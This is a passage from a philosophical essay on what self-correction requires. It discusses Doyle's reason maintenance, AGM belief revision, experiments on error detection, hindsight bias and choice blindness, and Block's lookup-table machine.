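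Nor does the proof show that anything reads the state and compares it with the truth. Imagine a wooden machine with eight grooves. Its answers at eight drop a ball into one of them. At noon the truths set some rails, and the ball rolls from its groove into a tray labelled with the right verdicts. The machine has enough states, but no part of it looks up an old answer or checks one. (Block's lookup-table machine is similar in this respect, since its place in the stored list depends on the conversation so far.)

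On an undemanding view of representation, the groove does seem to represent the old answers, because whether it is occupied depends on them and in turn leads to suitable verdicts. But on that view a being needs very little to have an inner representation of its past judgements, and the proof does not support the richer picture, in which an assessor consults a store of them.

The proof also doesn't explain what makes the verdicts self-correction, since Ana would need eight states to assess Ben's three answers from memory too. And it is about the ability to get every verdict right for every possible pattern. Ana can find one old mistake without that ability, by luck or from yesterday's notice.

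### Doyle's stored reasons

A being could have plenty of memory and still retain nothing about its past judgements. Formal models of belief change show this clearly because they specify exactly what a believer keeps. In 1979, Jon Doyle built one of the best-known models, a "truth maintenance" program. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), he describes a simplified version and compares it with its main rival.

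The program works with nodes, which may stand for beliefs, and with reasons that connect them. A node is "in" if the program currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. Each reason has the form (I, O, c) and requires the program to accept node c if it accepts every node in list I and none in list O. The program accepts a node only if it can trace a non-circular argument for it.

Suppose Ana reads the notice at eight and concludes that the bridge is closed. She also knows that the number 9 bus can't run when the bridge is closed, so she concludes that the bus has stopped. Her reasons are:

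1. ({}, {}, the notice says "closed")
2. ({the notice says "closed"}, {the notice is out of date}, the bridge is closed)
3. ({the bridge is closed}, {}, the bus has stopped)

All three conclusions are in. At noon Ana learns that the notice is out of date, and the system adds a reason for accepting this. Reason 2 no longer applies. Because "the bridge is closed" has no other support, it goes out, and "the bus has stopped" goes out with it. If Ana had also heard that the drivers were on strike, she would have had a separate reason to think the bus had stopped, and that belief would have stayed in.

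In this case the system keeps a record of reasons but no record that Ana made a mistake, even though dropping the bad conclusion and whatever she built on it looks a good deal like learning from one. Suppose she had learned that the notice was out of date before she read it. She would never have concluded that the bridge was closed, but the system would still end up with exactly the same reasons and nodes. By the argument about shared states, nothing it did later could depend on whether it had once accepted that the bridge was closed.

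Doyle's system keeps more evidence of its past beliefs when it finds a contradiction. Suppose Ana sees cars crossing the bridge. Someone has to tell the system that "the bridge is closed" and "cars are crossing" conflict, because it has no access to what its nodes mean. It then traces the arguments behind the conflict, chooses an assumption to give up, and adds a reason against it, which here might be a reason to think the notice is out of date. That new reason is some evidence that the system once accepted that the bridge was closed. But the bridge may have been closed at eight and reopened at eleven, in which case there was nothing wrong with the notice. The system has resolved the conflict without settling whether the earlier belief was mistaken when Ana formed it.

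The system leaves a contradiction in place if the arguments behind it contain no assumption of this kind. Harman thinks that people should sometimes do the same. Someone who finds an inconsistency in her beliefs but has no time to work out what to change may do best to live with it and keep it isolated.

### The AGM theory on the same example

The main rival, AGM, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who in *On the logic of theory change* (1985) studied ways of removing a proposition from a theory and of revising the theory. AGM represents Ana's beliefs as a set K of sentences that contains everything that follows from them. Nobody has all those beliefs in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that for Levi, whose distinction between commitment and performance came up earlier, the set contains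 what the believer is committed to.

K can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision adds a sentence and removes others if needed for consistency. If Ana learns φ, her new set is K ∗ φ. The theory requires, among other things, that the new set contains φ, that it is consistent unless φ contradicts itself, and that Ana gives up nothing if φ is compatible with everything she believes.

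Now let c be "the bridge is closed" and s be "the bus has stopped". At eight K contains c, s and "if c then s". At noon Ana learns that the bridge is open, so she must remove c and add not-c. Since c was in K, two weaker sentences were in it as well:

- c or not-s: the bridge is closed or the bus is running
- c or s: the bridge is closed or the bus has stopped

Together these imply c, so she can't keep both. In the theory, which one she keeps depends on "epistemic entrenchment", an ordering of sentences by how reluctant Ana is to give them up. If she thinks that only a closed bridge would stop the bus, she will keep "c or not-s" and drop "c or s". She then has to drop s too, because s implies "c or s". When she adds not-c, it and "c or not-s" together imply that the bus is running. But if she also believes in the strike, she will keep "c or s" and go on believing that the bus has stopped.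 Doyle discusses an example from Gärdenfors with the same structure, about whether Oscar is wearing his hat because of the rain.

So the ordering can do much of what Doyle's stored reasons do. It also leads Ana to believe that the bus is running, whereas Doyle's system had only stopped accepting that it wasn't. But the ordering doesn't fully replace the reasons. One proposed way of deriving reasons from the ordering allows one belief to be a reason for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first, so there may be no starting point to trace them back to.

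The AGM theory doesn't record Ana's mistake either. Another person, Bea, believed all morning that the bridge was open and the bus was running. When Ana learns that the bridge is open, and only a closure would have stopped the bus, her belief set comes to consist of not-c, not-s and their consequences. Bea already had the same belief set, and learning that the bridge is open doesn't change it. If they retained only their belief sets, Ana couldn't be in a position to say that she had been wrong unless Bea was also in a position to say this about herself.

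A natural response is to let K include sentences about Ana's own beliefs, but Friedman and Halpern show in *Belief Revision* that this makes even rules that seemed beyond controversy unreasonable. Suppose Ben truthfully tells Ana at eleven that the bridge is open but she doesn't believe it is. The rule that she must believe what she learns requires her to accept both halves of that statement, but the second half stops being true as soon as she believes the first.

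Sentences that state a time avoid this problem. "At eight I judged that the bridge was closed" remains true whatever Ana believes at noon. If K contains this sentence and she learns that the bridge was open at eight, it follows that she was mistaken. Doyle's system could have a node for the same sentence. So both models can allow for self-correction, but neither has a rule that adds such a sentence whenever Ana makes a judgement.

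### Why repeated revision needs more than a belief set

A belief set doesn't contain enough information even for ordinary changes of mind. In another example from Friedman and Halpern, someone believes p and q and then learns that at least one of them is false. She should give up whichever she is less sure of, but her belief set is the same either way, so it can't determine what she should believe next.

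The entrenchment ordering in AGM theory can represent the difference, but the theory has no rule for what the ordering should be after a revision. This matters as soon as Ana learns a second thing. She may also become surer of something she already believed when she learns it again, which won't change her belief set but may change how she responds to later news.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl dealt with repeated revision by replacing belief sets with "epistemic states". *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) explains that each state comes with an ordering of all possible situations by plausibility, though Darwiche and Pearl didn't commit to a single way of representing the state. Ana believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations. When she learns something, the whole ordering may change, and she uses the resulting ordering the next time she revises her beliefs.

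Storing these orderings can take a lot of memory. Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible situations, and there are 545,835 ways to rank eight situations if ties are allowed. Any two of these rankings could lead Ana to different beliefs after some further news, so a being that could have any of them would need a separate state for each, compared with eight states for correct verdicts on three answers.

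Listing every comparison between situations takes space that grows exponentially with the number of questions. Liberatore (2023), in *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, points out that most work on iterated belief revision neglects this growth. To save space, some researchers store the sequence of things the believer has learned and compute the ranking of situations only when they need it. The most compact of the four methods he compares stores a history of "lexicographic" revisions. Each revision ranks every situation in which the new sentence is true above every situation in which it is false, and uses the earlier ranking to break ties. If Ana learns that the library is open and then that the bridge is open, the two sentences produce a ranking with four levels, and n such sentences would produce 2ⁿ levels.

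An ordering can still lose all trace of a mistake. Suppose Ana begins with no opinion, learns that the bridge is closed (c) and then learns that it is open (not-c). The second revision ranks every situation with an open bridge above every situation with a closed one. The first revision did nothing except rank them the other way round, so she ends with the same ordering as someone who only ever learned not-c.

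If she stores the history itself, however, she still has "c, then not-c". She can recover what she believed before the correction by computing her beliefs from the first revision alone. This is another way of working out an old judgement, but now she has kept what she needs to do it. In *Can we forget how we learned?*, Liberatore (2024) studies when a history can do without its first revision. That revision may be redundant because it repeats a later one, but it can also be redundant when no later revision implies it. For example, suppose Ana learns that the bridge and the library are either both open or both closed, then that the bridge is open, and then that the library is open. The last two revisions already rank all four possible situations without ties, so the first can be dropped. Checking whether a revision is redundant can be hard even when there are only two.

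But Ana may need an item to find her past mistakes even if it is redundant for her present state. Deleting c from "c, then not-c" destroys her only record of the error, although it changes neither what she believes nor how she would respond to further news about the bridge.

### Harman on forgetting one's reasons

Harman concludes that people don't keep anything like Doyle's records of which beliefs support which. According to Doyle, Harman relies on experiments in which people seldom remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after its original basis has been discredited. Harman also defends this practice, arguing that people may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to give it up. Gärdenfors adds that keeping such records would take more effort than it was worth, because people seldom lose the justification for a belief.

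Doyle replies that a useful program need not work as people do, and that a system can record reasons without always using them or being able to report them. He also argues that if the entrenchment ordering contained all the information in the reasons, keeping it up to date would take about as much work as keeping the reasons. These answers seem good for a program, but they don't show that people store their reasons. Doyle accepts that his original system is a poor match for how people behave.

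But Harman's conclusion concerns only part of what Ana needs to correct herself. Suppose she has forgotten why she thought the bridge was closed. When she hears that yesterday's notice was still up, she won't connect this with her belief, so she may keep the belief. But if she sees cars on the bridge and learns that it never closed, she needs to know only what she judged at eight. Forgetting her reasons makes some mistakes harder to notice and explain, but it doesn't stop her from recognising this one.

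Doyle also shows how his system could imitate the people Harman describes. The first time it accepts a belief, it adds a standing reason to go on accepting that belief unless something directly challenges it. For the bridge, the reason would be:

({}, {something has directly challenged "the bridge is closed"}, the bridge is closed)

With the standing reason in place, Ana still believes that the bridge is closed after she discovers that the notice was out of date. She gives up the belief only when she sees the cars and counts this as a direct challenge. The system added the standing reason because it had accepted the belief, so that reason is a record of the earlier judgement and can remain after the belief has gone. The system would never have added it if Ana had known from the start that the notice was out of date and had no other reason to think the bridge was closed. So a device for keeping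 beliefs without their original reasons leaves the kind of trace that the simpler version of the system lacked, although nothing in the system yet uses it to conclude that Ana was wrong.

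## How do people and animals find out that they were wrong?

Doyle could choose what his program kept, but psychologists have to run experiments to learn what people keep. Many of these experiments are about mistakes that people notice within a second of making them.

### Correcting an error without being told

Rabbitt (1966) gave people tasks in which each signal called for one of four or ten possible responses. When people corrected a mistake, the correcting response came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than an equivalent correct response, and their next correct response was slower than usual. *What is left after an error?* describes another of Rabbitt's experiments, in which skilled typists noticed and corrected their mistakes without seeing their hands or the text.

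A typist who notices a mistake without seeing the page must be relying on something inside her, such as the feel of the key or a copy of the command her brain sent to her finger. So she has an inner record of which key she hit, though she needs it only for a moment.

However, she could correct the letter quickly without judging that she had made a mistake. Suppose she hit a key before her brain had finished working out which one was right. When it finished a moment later, she hit the right key. The second response would be quick because her brain had already done most of the work for it. That would be replacement, and we can't tell from Rabbitt's timings whether she also judged that the first key was wrong.

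### Brain signals and noticing an error

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two changes in voltage after an error. The "error-related negativity" peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the wrong response, and the "error positivity" appears roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response. On one account, the early signal reflects a mismatch between the response a person made and the one the task required. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* mentions two other proposals: that the signal reflects a conflict between competing responses, or that it reflects a failed prediction.

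Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, recorded both signals in fifteen students. A circle flashed on one side of a screen, and the students had to look the other way. A second later a cross appeared where they should have been looking, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had first looked towards the circle. They looked towards the circle first on nearly a fifth of trials. After about 97 per cent of these errors their eyes moved in the right direction, but they reported only about two errors in five.

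The early signal was about the same size whether or not the student reported the error, while the late signal was much larger for reported errors. Students also slowed down after errors they reported, taking 349 milliseconds to start their next correct eye movement, compared with 321 after errors they didn't.

So people can correct an error without judging that they made one. If the mismatch account of the early signal is correct, something in the student's brain even compared the wrong movement with the right one, but the comparison didn't lead to a judgement that the student could report. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues admit that the student may instead have noticed the error and forgotten it by the time the cross appeared. That would be a failure of memory rather than of assessment.

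Researchers still disagree about how closely the early signal is connected with noticing an error. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* lists several studies that found no connection. But *Error awareness and the insula* cites others in which the early signal was smaller when people were less likely to notice the error, including one that used the same kind of eye-movement task.

Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, tested whether people could notice an error without the early signal. Their 33 participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys according to the middle letter. The other letters always belonged to a different key, and participants knew that pressing that key was always an error. In a third of the trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter. Participants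 then could not know the right answer, but they could know that they were wrong if they had pressed the key for the surrounding letters.

Most participants could report these errors, and their reports were associated with the late signal but not the early one. The researchers had to recruit more people than planned because some participants didn't detect enough errors.

In the eye-movement experiment, people often replaced a wrong response without judging it wrong. Participants in the letter experiment judged a response wrong even though they never got the right answer, so their judgement is difficult to explain by a right answer that arrived late. To report the error, they had to know which key they had pressed and compare it with the rule.

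### Changing one's mind during a movement

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, studied choices that people reversed while still carrying them out. Three people watched a cloud of moving dots and moved a handle to a left or right target to show which way most of the dots were going. Each did 1,500 test trials. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, but the handle sometimes set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and all three people were more accurate at the end of their movements than at the start.

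People could change their minds because their first choice hadn't used everything they had seen. The sight of the dots takes time to affect a decision, and the decision takes time to move the hand. Resulaj and colleagues estimated that these delays left 300 to 400 milliseconds of evidence unused. The dots moved partly at random, so on any trial they might favour one direction early and the other late. The early fluctuations tended to support the person's first choice, but on trials with a change of mind, the last dots before the movement tended to support the opposite choice.

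In the researchers' model, evidence for "right" adds to a running total and evidence for "left" subtracts from it. The person chooses right when the total reaches B and left when it reaches −B. After she chooses left, the remaining evidence continues to change the total, and she switches to right if it rises far enough before a deadline. For these three people, the total had to rise by between B and 2B, so it had to become positive, favouring right.

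In the model that fitted all three people's data better, the evidence needed to change a person's mind depends on which target she chose first. Her state after choosing is therefore a record of the choice, but like the frog's anticipation of a fly, it needn't last beyond the movement. The simpler model has her add up all the evidence and finish at whichever target it favours, so she wouldn't need to keep track of her first choice, but it predicts too many changes of mind.

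The person's new judgement is still about the dots. The dots' direction doesn't change during a trial, so if "right" is correct, "left" was a mistake, but the swerve doesn't show that she concluded this. Resulaj and colleagues also say that their model would need additions to cover changes of mind that depend on memory, such as Ana's.

Other experiments have found similar changes of mind. In *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, people judging brightness changed their minds on 23.91 per cent of trials. They corrected an error on 18.53 per cent of trials and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.38 per cent, so their accuracy rose from 66.95 to 80.10 per cent. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients under no time pressure changed their minds on about a tenth of trials while the evidence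 was still on the screen.

But late evidence may not explain every case. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports changes of mind when no further evidence followed the first choice. Most came after slow first responses, so the researchers suggested that a different mechanism was responsible.

### What does it take to judge a choice wrong?

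Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models of how someone arrives at a degree of confidence in a choice. Confidence here means the probability, given the person's evidence, that the choice was right. The models differ in what that evidence is:

- In the first-order model, confidence depends on the same internal signal that produced the choice.
- In the postdecisional model, it depends on that signal and on further evidence that arrives after the choice.
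- In the second-order model, the choice and the rating depend on different signals, which may be correlated. The rater works out how likely the choice is to be right from its own signal, the choice itself, and its beliefs about how reliable the two signals are.

Suppose Ana has to choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right beforehand. A signal that is right 70 per cent of the time points to A, so she chooses A. Another signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time, then points to B. The signals' errors are independent, meaning that one signal being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong.

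| | If the answer is A | If the answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the choice signal says A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the rating signal says B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of both | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The probability that her choice was right is therefore

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37.

This is less than half, so she judges that she made an error. If both signals had indicated A, the probability would have been 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

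Her verdict can be mistaken too. In a hundred choices of this kind, the two signals will disagree about 38 times, and she will judge her choice wrong each time. About 24 of those choices will be errors, and the other 14 will have been right. She will also miss about six errors because both signals will be wrong.

Now suppose she has only the signal behind her choice. It points to A, so the probability that she chose correctly is 0.7. No signal of this kind could make her think she had probably chosen wrongly. If p is the probability of A given her evidence, she chooses A when p is above a half and B when it is below. The probability that she chose correctly is therefore the larger of p and 1 − p, which can't be less than a half.

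Wittgenstein's second copy of the newspaper was useless because it added no information to the first, and a rater similarly needs some information that didn't go into the choice. In the second-order model, Ana detects fewer of her errors as the two signals become more closely correlated. If they are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model becomes the first-order one, and she detects none.

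The extra information also has to be reliable enough to change the answer. If the second signal had been right only 60 per cent of the time, Ana's confidence would have fallen from 0.7 to about 0.61, and she would have kept her answer. Fleming and Daw's signals vary in strength between occasions, so a rater that is usually less reliable than the chooser can sometimes have strong enough evidence to judge the choice wrong.

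### Why must the rater know what was chosen?

Suppose the rater has the signal favouring B but doesn't know what Ana chose. It can conclude that B is 80 per cent likely, but it can't use this to judge her choice. It knows only that she is right 70 per cent of the time, so its confidence in her must be 0.7 whichever option its signal favours. When it learns that she chose A, its confidence falls to 0.37, whereas learning that she chose B would have raised it to 0.90.

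The choice also helps the rater estimate which answer is right, because it carries information from the signal that produced it. The rater's initial probability for B was 80 per cent. The information that Ana chose A should reduce this to about 63 per cent. In the postdecisional model, the choice adds no information about the right answer, because the rater already has all the evidence behind it. The rater still needs the choice to identify which option to rate.

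Fleming and Daw therefore predict that people who rate their confidence after choosing, rather than before, will be better at telling their right choices from their wrong ones and less confident on average. They compare this with an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. People who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished right from wrong answers better than people who rated it before. Their average confidence was also lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In both experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people also judged their own accuracy better when they had information about their response, but their average confidence fell in only one.

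The second-order model supports part of the argument for an inner mechanism: reliable self-correction needs a record of the choice and evidence at least partly separate from the evidence that led to it. But the person doesn't have to store the original evidence, and the record of the choice could be outside them. Fleming and Daw add that the calculation is the same for someone else's choice as for one's own. This fits Brandom's treatment of self-correction as a special case of correcting people, but it means that the calculation can't explain why a verdict counts as being about oneself.

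Fleming and Daw also describe evidence that people have a partly separate system for assessing their own judgements. Some patients with damage at the front of the brain are as accurate as other people on a visual task but worse at telling which of their answers are right. People with blindsight, whose damage is in the visual cortex, can guess well above chance about things they say they can't see, without knowing which guesses are right.

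### Do animals judge their own answers?

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which rhesus monkeys placed something like a bet on their own answers. A monkey saw six pictures, then had to touch the one that reappeared in a set of nine. It then chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing if it had been wrong. The other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

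*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that four monkeys wagered more time on right answers than on wrong ones, in both a memory task and a perceptual task. Monkeys can also judge their chances before a test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a recent review, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories, since they tend to decline a memory test after a long delay or when they had nothing to remember.

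In *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), Peter Carruthers gives a simpler explanation for results of this kind. An animal can have stronger or weaker expectations about the world and act on them without representing any of its own mental states. After touching a picture, a monkey might expect food strongly or weakly, and a weak expectation would make it more likely to choose the safe icon. The expectation would be about food, not about whether an earlier judgement was true.

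The first-order model of confidence makes this explanation more plausible. In that model, confidence never falls below 50%, but it is higher on average after right choices than after wrong ones. So the monkeys' bets could reflect different degrees of confidence even if no monkey ever thought its answer was probably wrong. A more informative test would be to let a monkey take back its answer for a penalty and see whether it did so mainly after errors. Even then, the monkey might only have changed its mind about the picture.

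*Mice monitor their timing errors* tested whether mice could tell how far they had missed a target. The mice had to reproduce a time interval, and the amount of reward they expected varied with the size of their errors. This is hard to explain with a single signal. If a mouse simply responded when its inner clock reached the target, it would always seem to have been exactly right when it checked the same clock against the same target. To detect an error, it needs another measure of the time or a steadier idea of the target than the one it acted on. The researchers describe this as a rudimentary form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Carruthers could accept that the mouse has this extra information and still say that it only expects less food, without judging that it responded too early or too late.

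*Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* looks for confidence and error monitoring in 12- and 18-month-old infants, using the early brain signal and their persistence in searching for a reward. The signal can't show that infants think they were wrong, because adults also produce it after errors they don't report. On persistence, the paper mentions that a simple comparison between accumulated evidence and the level needed for a decision can explain how long rats wait for a reward.

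### Why do people misremember what they thought?

In all these experiments, the earlier response was only seconds old. Ana has to remember a judgement from four hours ago, and she now knows the truth about the bridge, which can distort her memory of what she thought.

Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. They reported in 1975 that when students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. This tendency to exaggerate what one knew beforehand is called hindsight bias. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes it as robust across many materials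 and tasks.

*Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives an example of how researchers test for hindsight bias. They ask someone how many muscles people use for talking, and she guesses 30. Later they tell her that the answer is 72 and ask her to recall her guess. She is likely to recall a number closer to 72.

*Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* sets out two explanations for hindsight bias. Learning the outcome may damage the memory of the earlier judgement or make it harder to retrieve. Alternatively, people may reconstruct the judgement by starting from the outcome and adjusting away from it, but not far enough.

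Suppose the bias makes people recall an answer that lies a third of the way from their original guess to the correct answer. If the correct answer is 72, the person who guessed 30 will recall guessing 44. She will still conclude, correctly, that her guess was too low, but she will think she was off by 28 when she was off by 42.

For a yes-or-no judgement, a smaller distortion can hide the error completely. At eight Ana might have been only 60 per cent sure that the bridge was closed. When she learns that it was open, the figure she remembers might fall by a quarter, to 45 per cent, and she concludes that she had thought the bridge was probably open. Even if she reasons well at noon, she won't correct herself, because she misremembers what she believed.

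People can partly set aside what they now know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) asked participants to judge the probability of an outcome three times. They found hindsight bias both when comparing a participant's earlier and later judgements and when comparing different participants. But participants who had judged knowing the outcome lowered their estimates when they then had to judge as if they didn't know it.

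### Failing to notice a swapped choice

A misleading external record can also prevent people from finding out what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then showed people the face they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials they secretly showed the other face instead. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people missed the swap on most of these trials and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Johansson and colleagues reported this "choice blindness" in 2005. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), researchers have since replicated it in a variety of domains, and people may even come to like the substituted option more.

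How often people notice a swap seems to depend on when researchers ask them. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports an experiment that tested 87 adolescents on two kinds of choice. They detected 11.1 and 9.5 per cent of the swaps at the time, but the rates rose to 57.8 and 54.8 per cent when researchers counted what they reported afterwards. Some may have been suspicious at the time but said nothing. Others may have learned enough from the later questions to think they had noticed all along, which would be another case of hindsight bias.

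The swapped photograph is an accurate record for anyone who knows about the trick, because it shows the face the person did not choose. But she assumes that it shows the face she picked, so she draws the wrong conclusion about her choice. If she changes her mind and says, "I was wrong to prefer her", she is criticising a preference she never had. Similarly, if Ben had edited the message on Ana's phone to say that the bridge was open, she might think that she had been right all morning.

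### Why do discredited beliefs persist?

Even someone who remembers her judgement accurately may fail to reassess it when she should. In a study published in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some participants that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. Later the researchers explained that they had made up the scores, but participants who had received good scores still tended to rate their own ability more highly than those who had received bad ones.

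*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* attributes this kind of persistence largely to the explanations people invent. A participant who is told she did well may explain her score by deciding that she is a perceptive reader. When the researchers withdraw the score, she still has the explanation, which now seems to support the belief on its own. Consistent with this, asking people to write down explanations for a claim makes them more likely to keep believing it, while asking them to explain an alternative claim makes them less likely to.

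Harman relies on experiments like these for his view that people don't keep track of their reasons. The participant goes wrong in assessing her belief, although a record of how she had come by it would have helped. Keeping a belief after losing the original evidence for it can be rational if one has since found good new evidence, but her only new support is an explanation of a result she never achieved.

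People sometimes give up a false belief when the evidence for it is withdrawn. *Unringing the bell* reports an experiment in which researchers led 52 per cent of participants to believe in an event that never happened to them. Immediately after the researchers explained the deception, only 6.8 per cent still believed the event had happened. False memories declined more slowly. Before the explanation, 13.8 per cent of participants reported one, and immediately afterwards 11 per cent did. Three days later, 6 per cent of those who completed a follow-up questionnaire still reported one.

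In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers used doctored videos to convince twenty people that they had performed actions they hadn't. Explaining the deception removed the videos' effect on what people believed, but not all of their effect on memory. Someone can therefore still seem to remember an event that she no longer believes happened. This is almost the opposite of the result of the suicide-note experiment, because she has rejected the belief but kept the memory that supported it.

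### Do people meet a strict storage requirement?

If correcting herself required a person to store her earlier judgement intact, retrieve it and compare it with the truth, people would correct themselves much less often than they think. The person who guessed 30 and remembers 44 wouldn't count as correcting herself, even though she rightly concludes that her guess was too low. Ana wouldn't count if she found her judgement on her phone and had no memory of it. Because people usually don't notice hindsight bias, they often couldn't tell which of their own admissions of error counted.

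A defender of this requirement could say that we overestimate how often we correct ourselves, and the swapped photographs give this some support. A participant who criticises a preference she never had hasn't corrected herself, however sincere she is. But her mistake is about which face she chose, and an accurate record on paper could have prevented it. The person who remembers 44 is wrong about the number but right that it was too low, and her verdict depends only on that.

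To find out that she was wrong, a person seems to need only enough knowledge of her earlier judgement to support her conclusion about it. If the right answer is 72, she can conclude that her guess was too low by knowing only that it was below 72, but to say how far out she was, she needs to know the number she guessed. A typist needs to know which key she has just hit, but she can forget it once she has corrected the letter. Records still matter, because when they are misleading, people overlook real errors or admit to ones they never made.

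The strict requirement would also be a problem for anyone who thinks that every believer must be able to find its own judgements mistaken. They would have to say that someone who could never accurately recall her earlier opinions had no beliefs at all, even if she could look those opinions up in her diary and see where she had gone wrong.

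## Could a system correct itself in behaviour alone?

People correct past judgements that they remember only patchily or find in messages on their phones, so self-correction does not require an intact judgement in an inner store. Someone might go further and say that it requires no inner process at all. If a being takes back its claims whenever a self-correcting person would, perhaps it corrects itself whatever goes on inside it.

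To match Ana in behaviour alone, a system has to match what she does, what she is disposed to do, and what she would have done given any other inputs. A recording that plays "I was wrong this morning" at noon produces the same words as Ana, but she is also disposed to say the same to her colleague if he asks. If Ben had told her that a repair crew reopened the bridge at eleven, she would have said that she was right at eight. If she had called the bridge open at eight, she would have had nothing to correct.

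Block lets the behaviourist also count capacities, meaning what a being would do if certain inner conditions held, such as having working muscles or wanting to cooperate. This covers people who correct themselves silently. Cameron describes a completely paralysed cosmologist who spends her days working out whether the universe will end by collapsing, while her doctors think she is in a coma. She could realise that yesterday's calculation was wrong and show no sign of it. Cameron still holds that her thoughts can be interpreted, because she could express them if she had a working output, such as an implant that let her move a cursor.

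It is hard to see how a being could merely pretend to have all these capacities. Someone who feels no pain could pretend perfectly to be in pain. But suppose Ana only pretends to find her own mistakes. To say "I was wrong" at the right moments, whatever Ben tells her, she has to keep track of what she said and work out whether it was true, and in doing so she actually finds her mistakes. Block makes the same point about intelligence, and then describes a machine that seems to keep up the pretence without doing the work.

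### The lookup-table machine

Block designed his machine to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed remarks with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In one version, the programmers prepare the machine as follows:

1. They list every remark that Ben could type first, and write one sensible reply to each.
2. For each of those exchanges, they list every remark that he could type next, and again write one sensible reply to each.
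3. They continue until they have covered every conversation that fits into an hour.

When Ben types something, the machine finds the entry for everything he has typed so far and prints the reply stored there. It does nothing else. Four of its entries might be:

| Ben's first remark | Ben's second remark | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bridge open? | (none yet) | No, it's closed. |
| Is the bridge open? | The bridge has been open all day. | Then I was wrong earlier. |
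| Is the library open? | (none yet) | Yes, until six. |
| Is the library open? | The bridge has been open all day. | Good, I'll walk home that way. |

Ben makes the same second remark in both conversations, but the machine takes something back only in the one where it had printed that the bridge was closed. If he criticises it further, it can print an apology and a promise to be more careful, so it also behaves as if it met Bilgrami's requirement of being ready to accept criticism.

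The table grows very quickly. Suppose that Ben has only ten possible remarks each turn. The programmers must write 10 entries for his first remark, 100 for his first two and 1,000 for his first three, which makes 1,110 entries for three turns. For n turns the total is

10 + 10² + … + 10ⁿ = (10ⁿ⁺¹ − 10) / 9,

so twenty turns need about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries. Ordinary conversation is far worse. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, lets the judge type up to 500 characters a turn, mostly in common words, and very roughly estimates that this allows 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ different remarks. Fifty such turns would need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries.

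But the machine needs little memory to keep its place in the table. By the end of the twenty-turn conversation, 67 on-off switches are enough to record which of the 10²⁰ possible sequences of remarks Ben has typed. That sequence determines every reply the machine has given, so if any earlier reply had been different, the machine would now be at a different place. Its place is therefore a record of its earlier judgements, if it makes any, and meets the proof's minimum memory requirement for correct verdicts.

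The machine doesn't seem to assess its earlier statements. When it prints "Then I was wrong earlier", it doesn't seem to have compared "closed" with "open all day". A programmer made that comparison while writing the entry, and had to make it again for the conversation in which Ben mentions the weather before the bridge. Because the programmer wrote each correction separately, mistyping one entry so that the machine printed that it had been right would not have changed its replies in any other conversation. Ana, however, would make mistakes about bridges, libraries and markets alike if she no longer understood the difference between open and closed.

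### Block's argument from the machine

Block uses the machine to argue that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason:

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything that anyone types.
2. The machine has no intelligence.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the being produces it.

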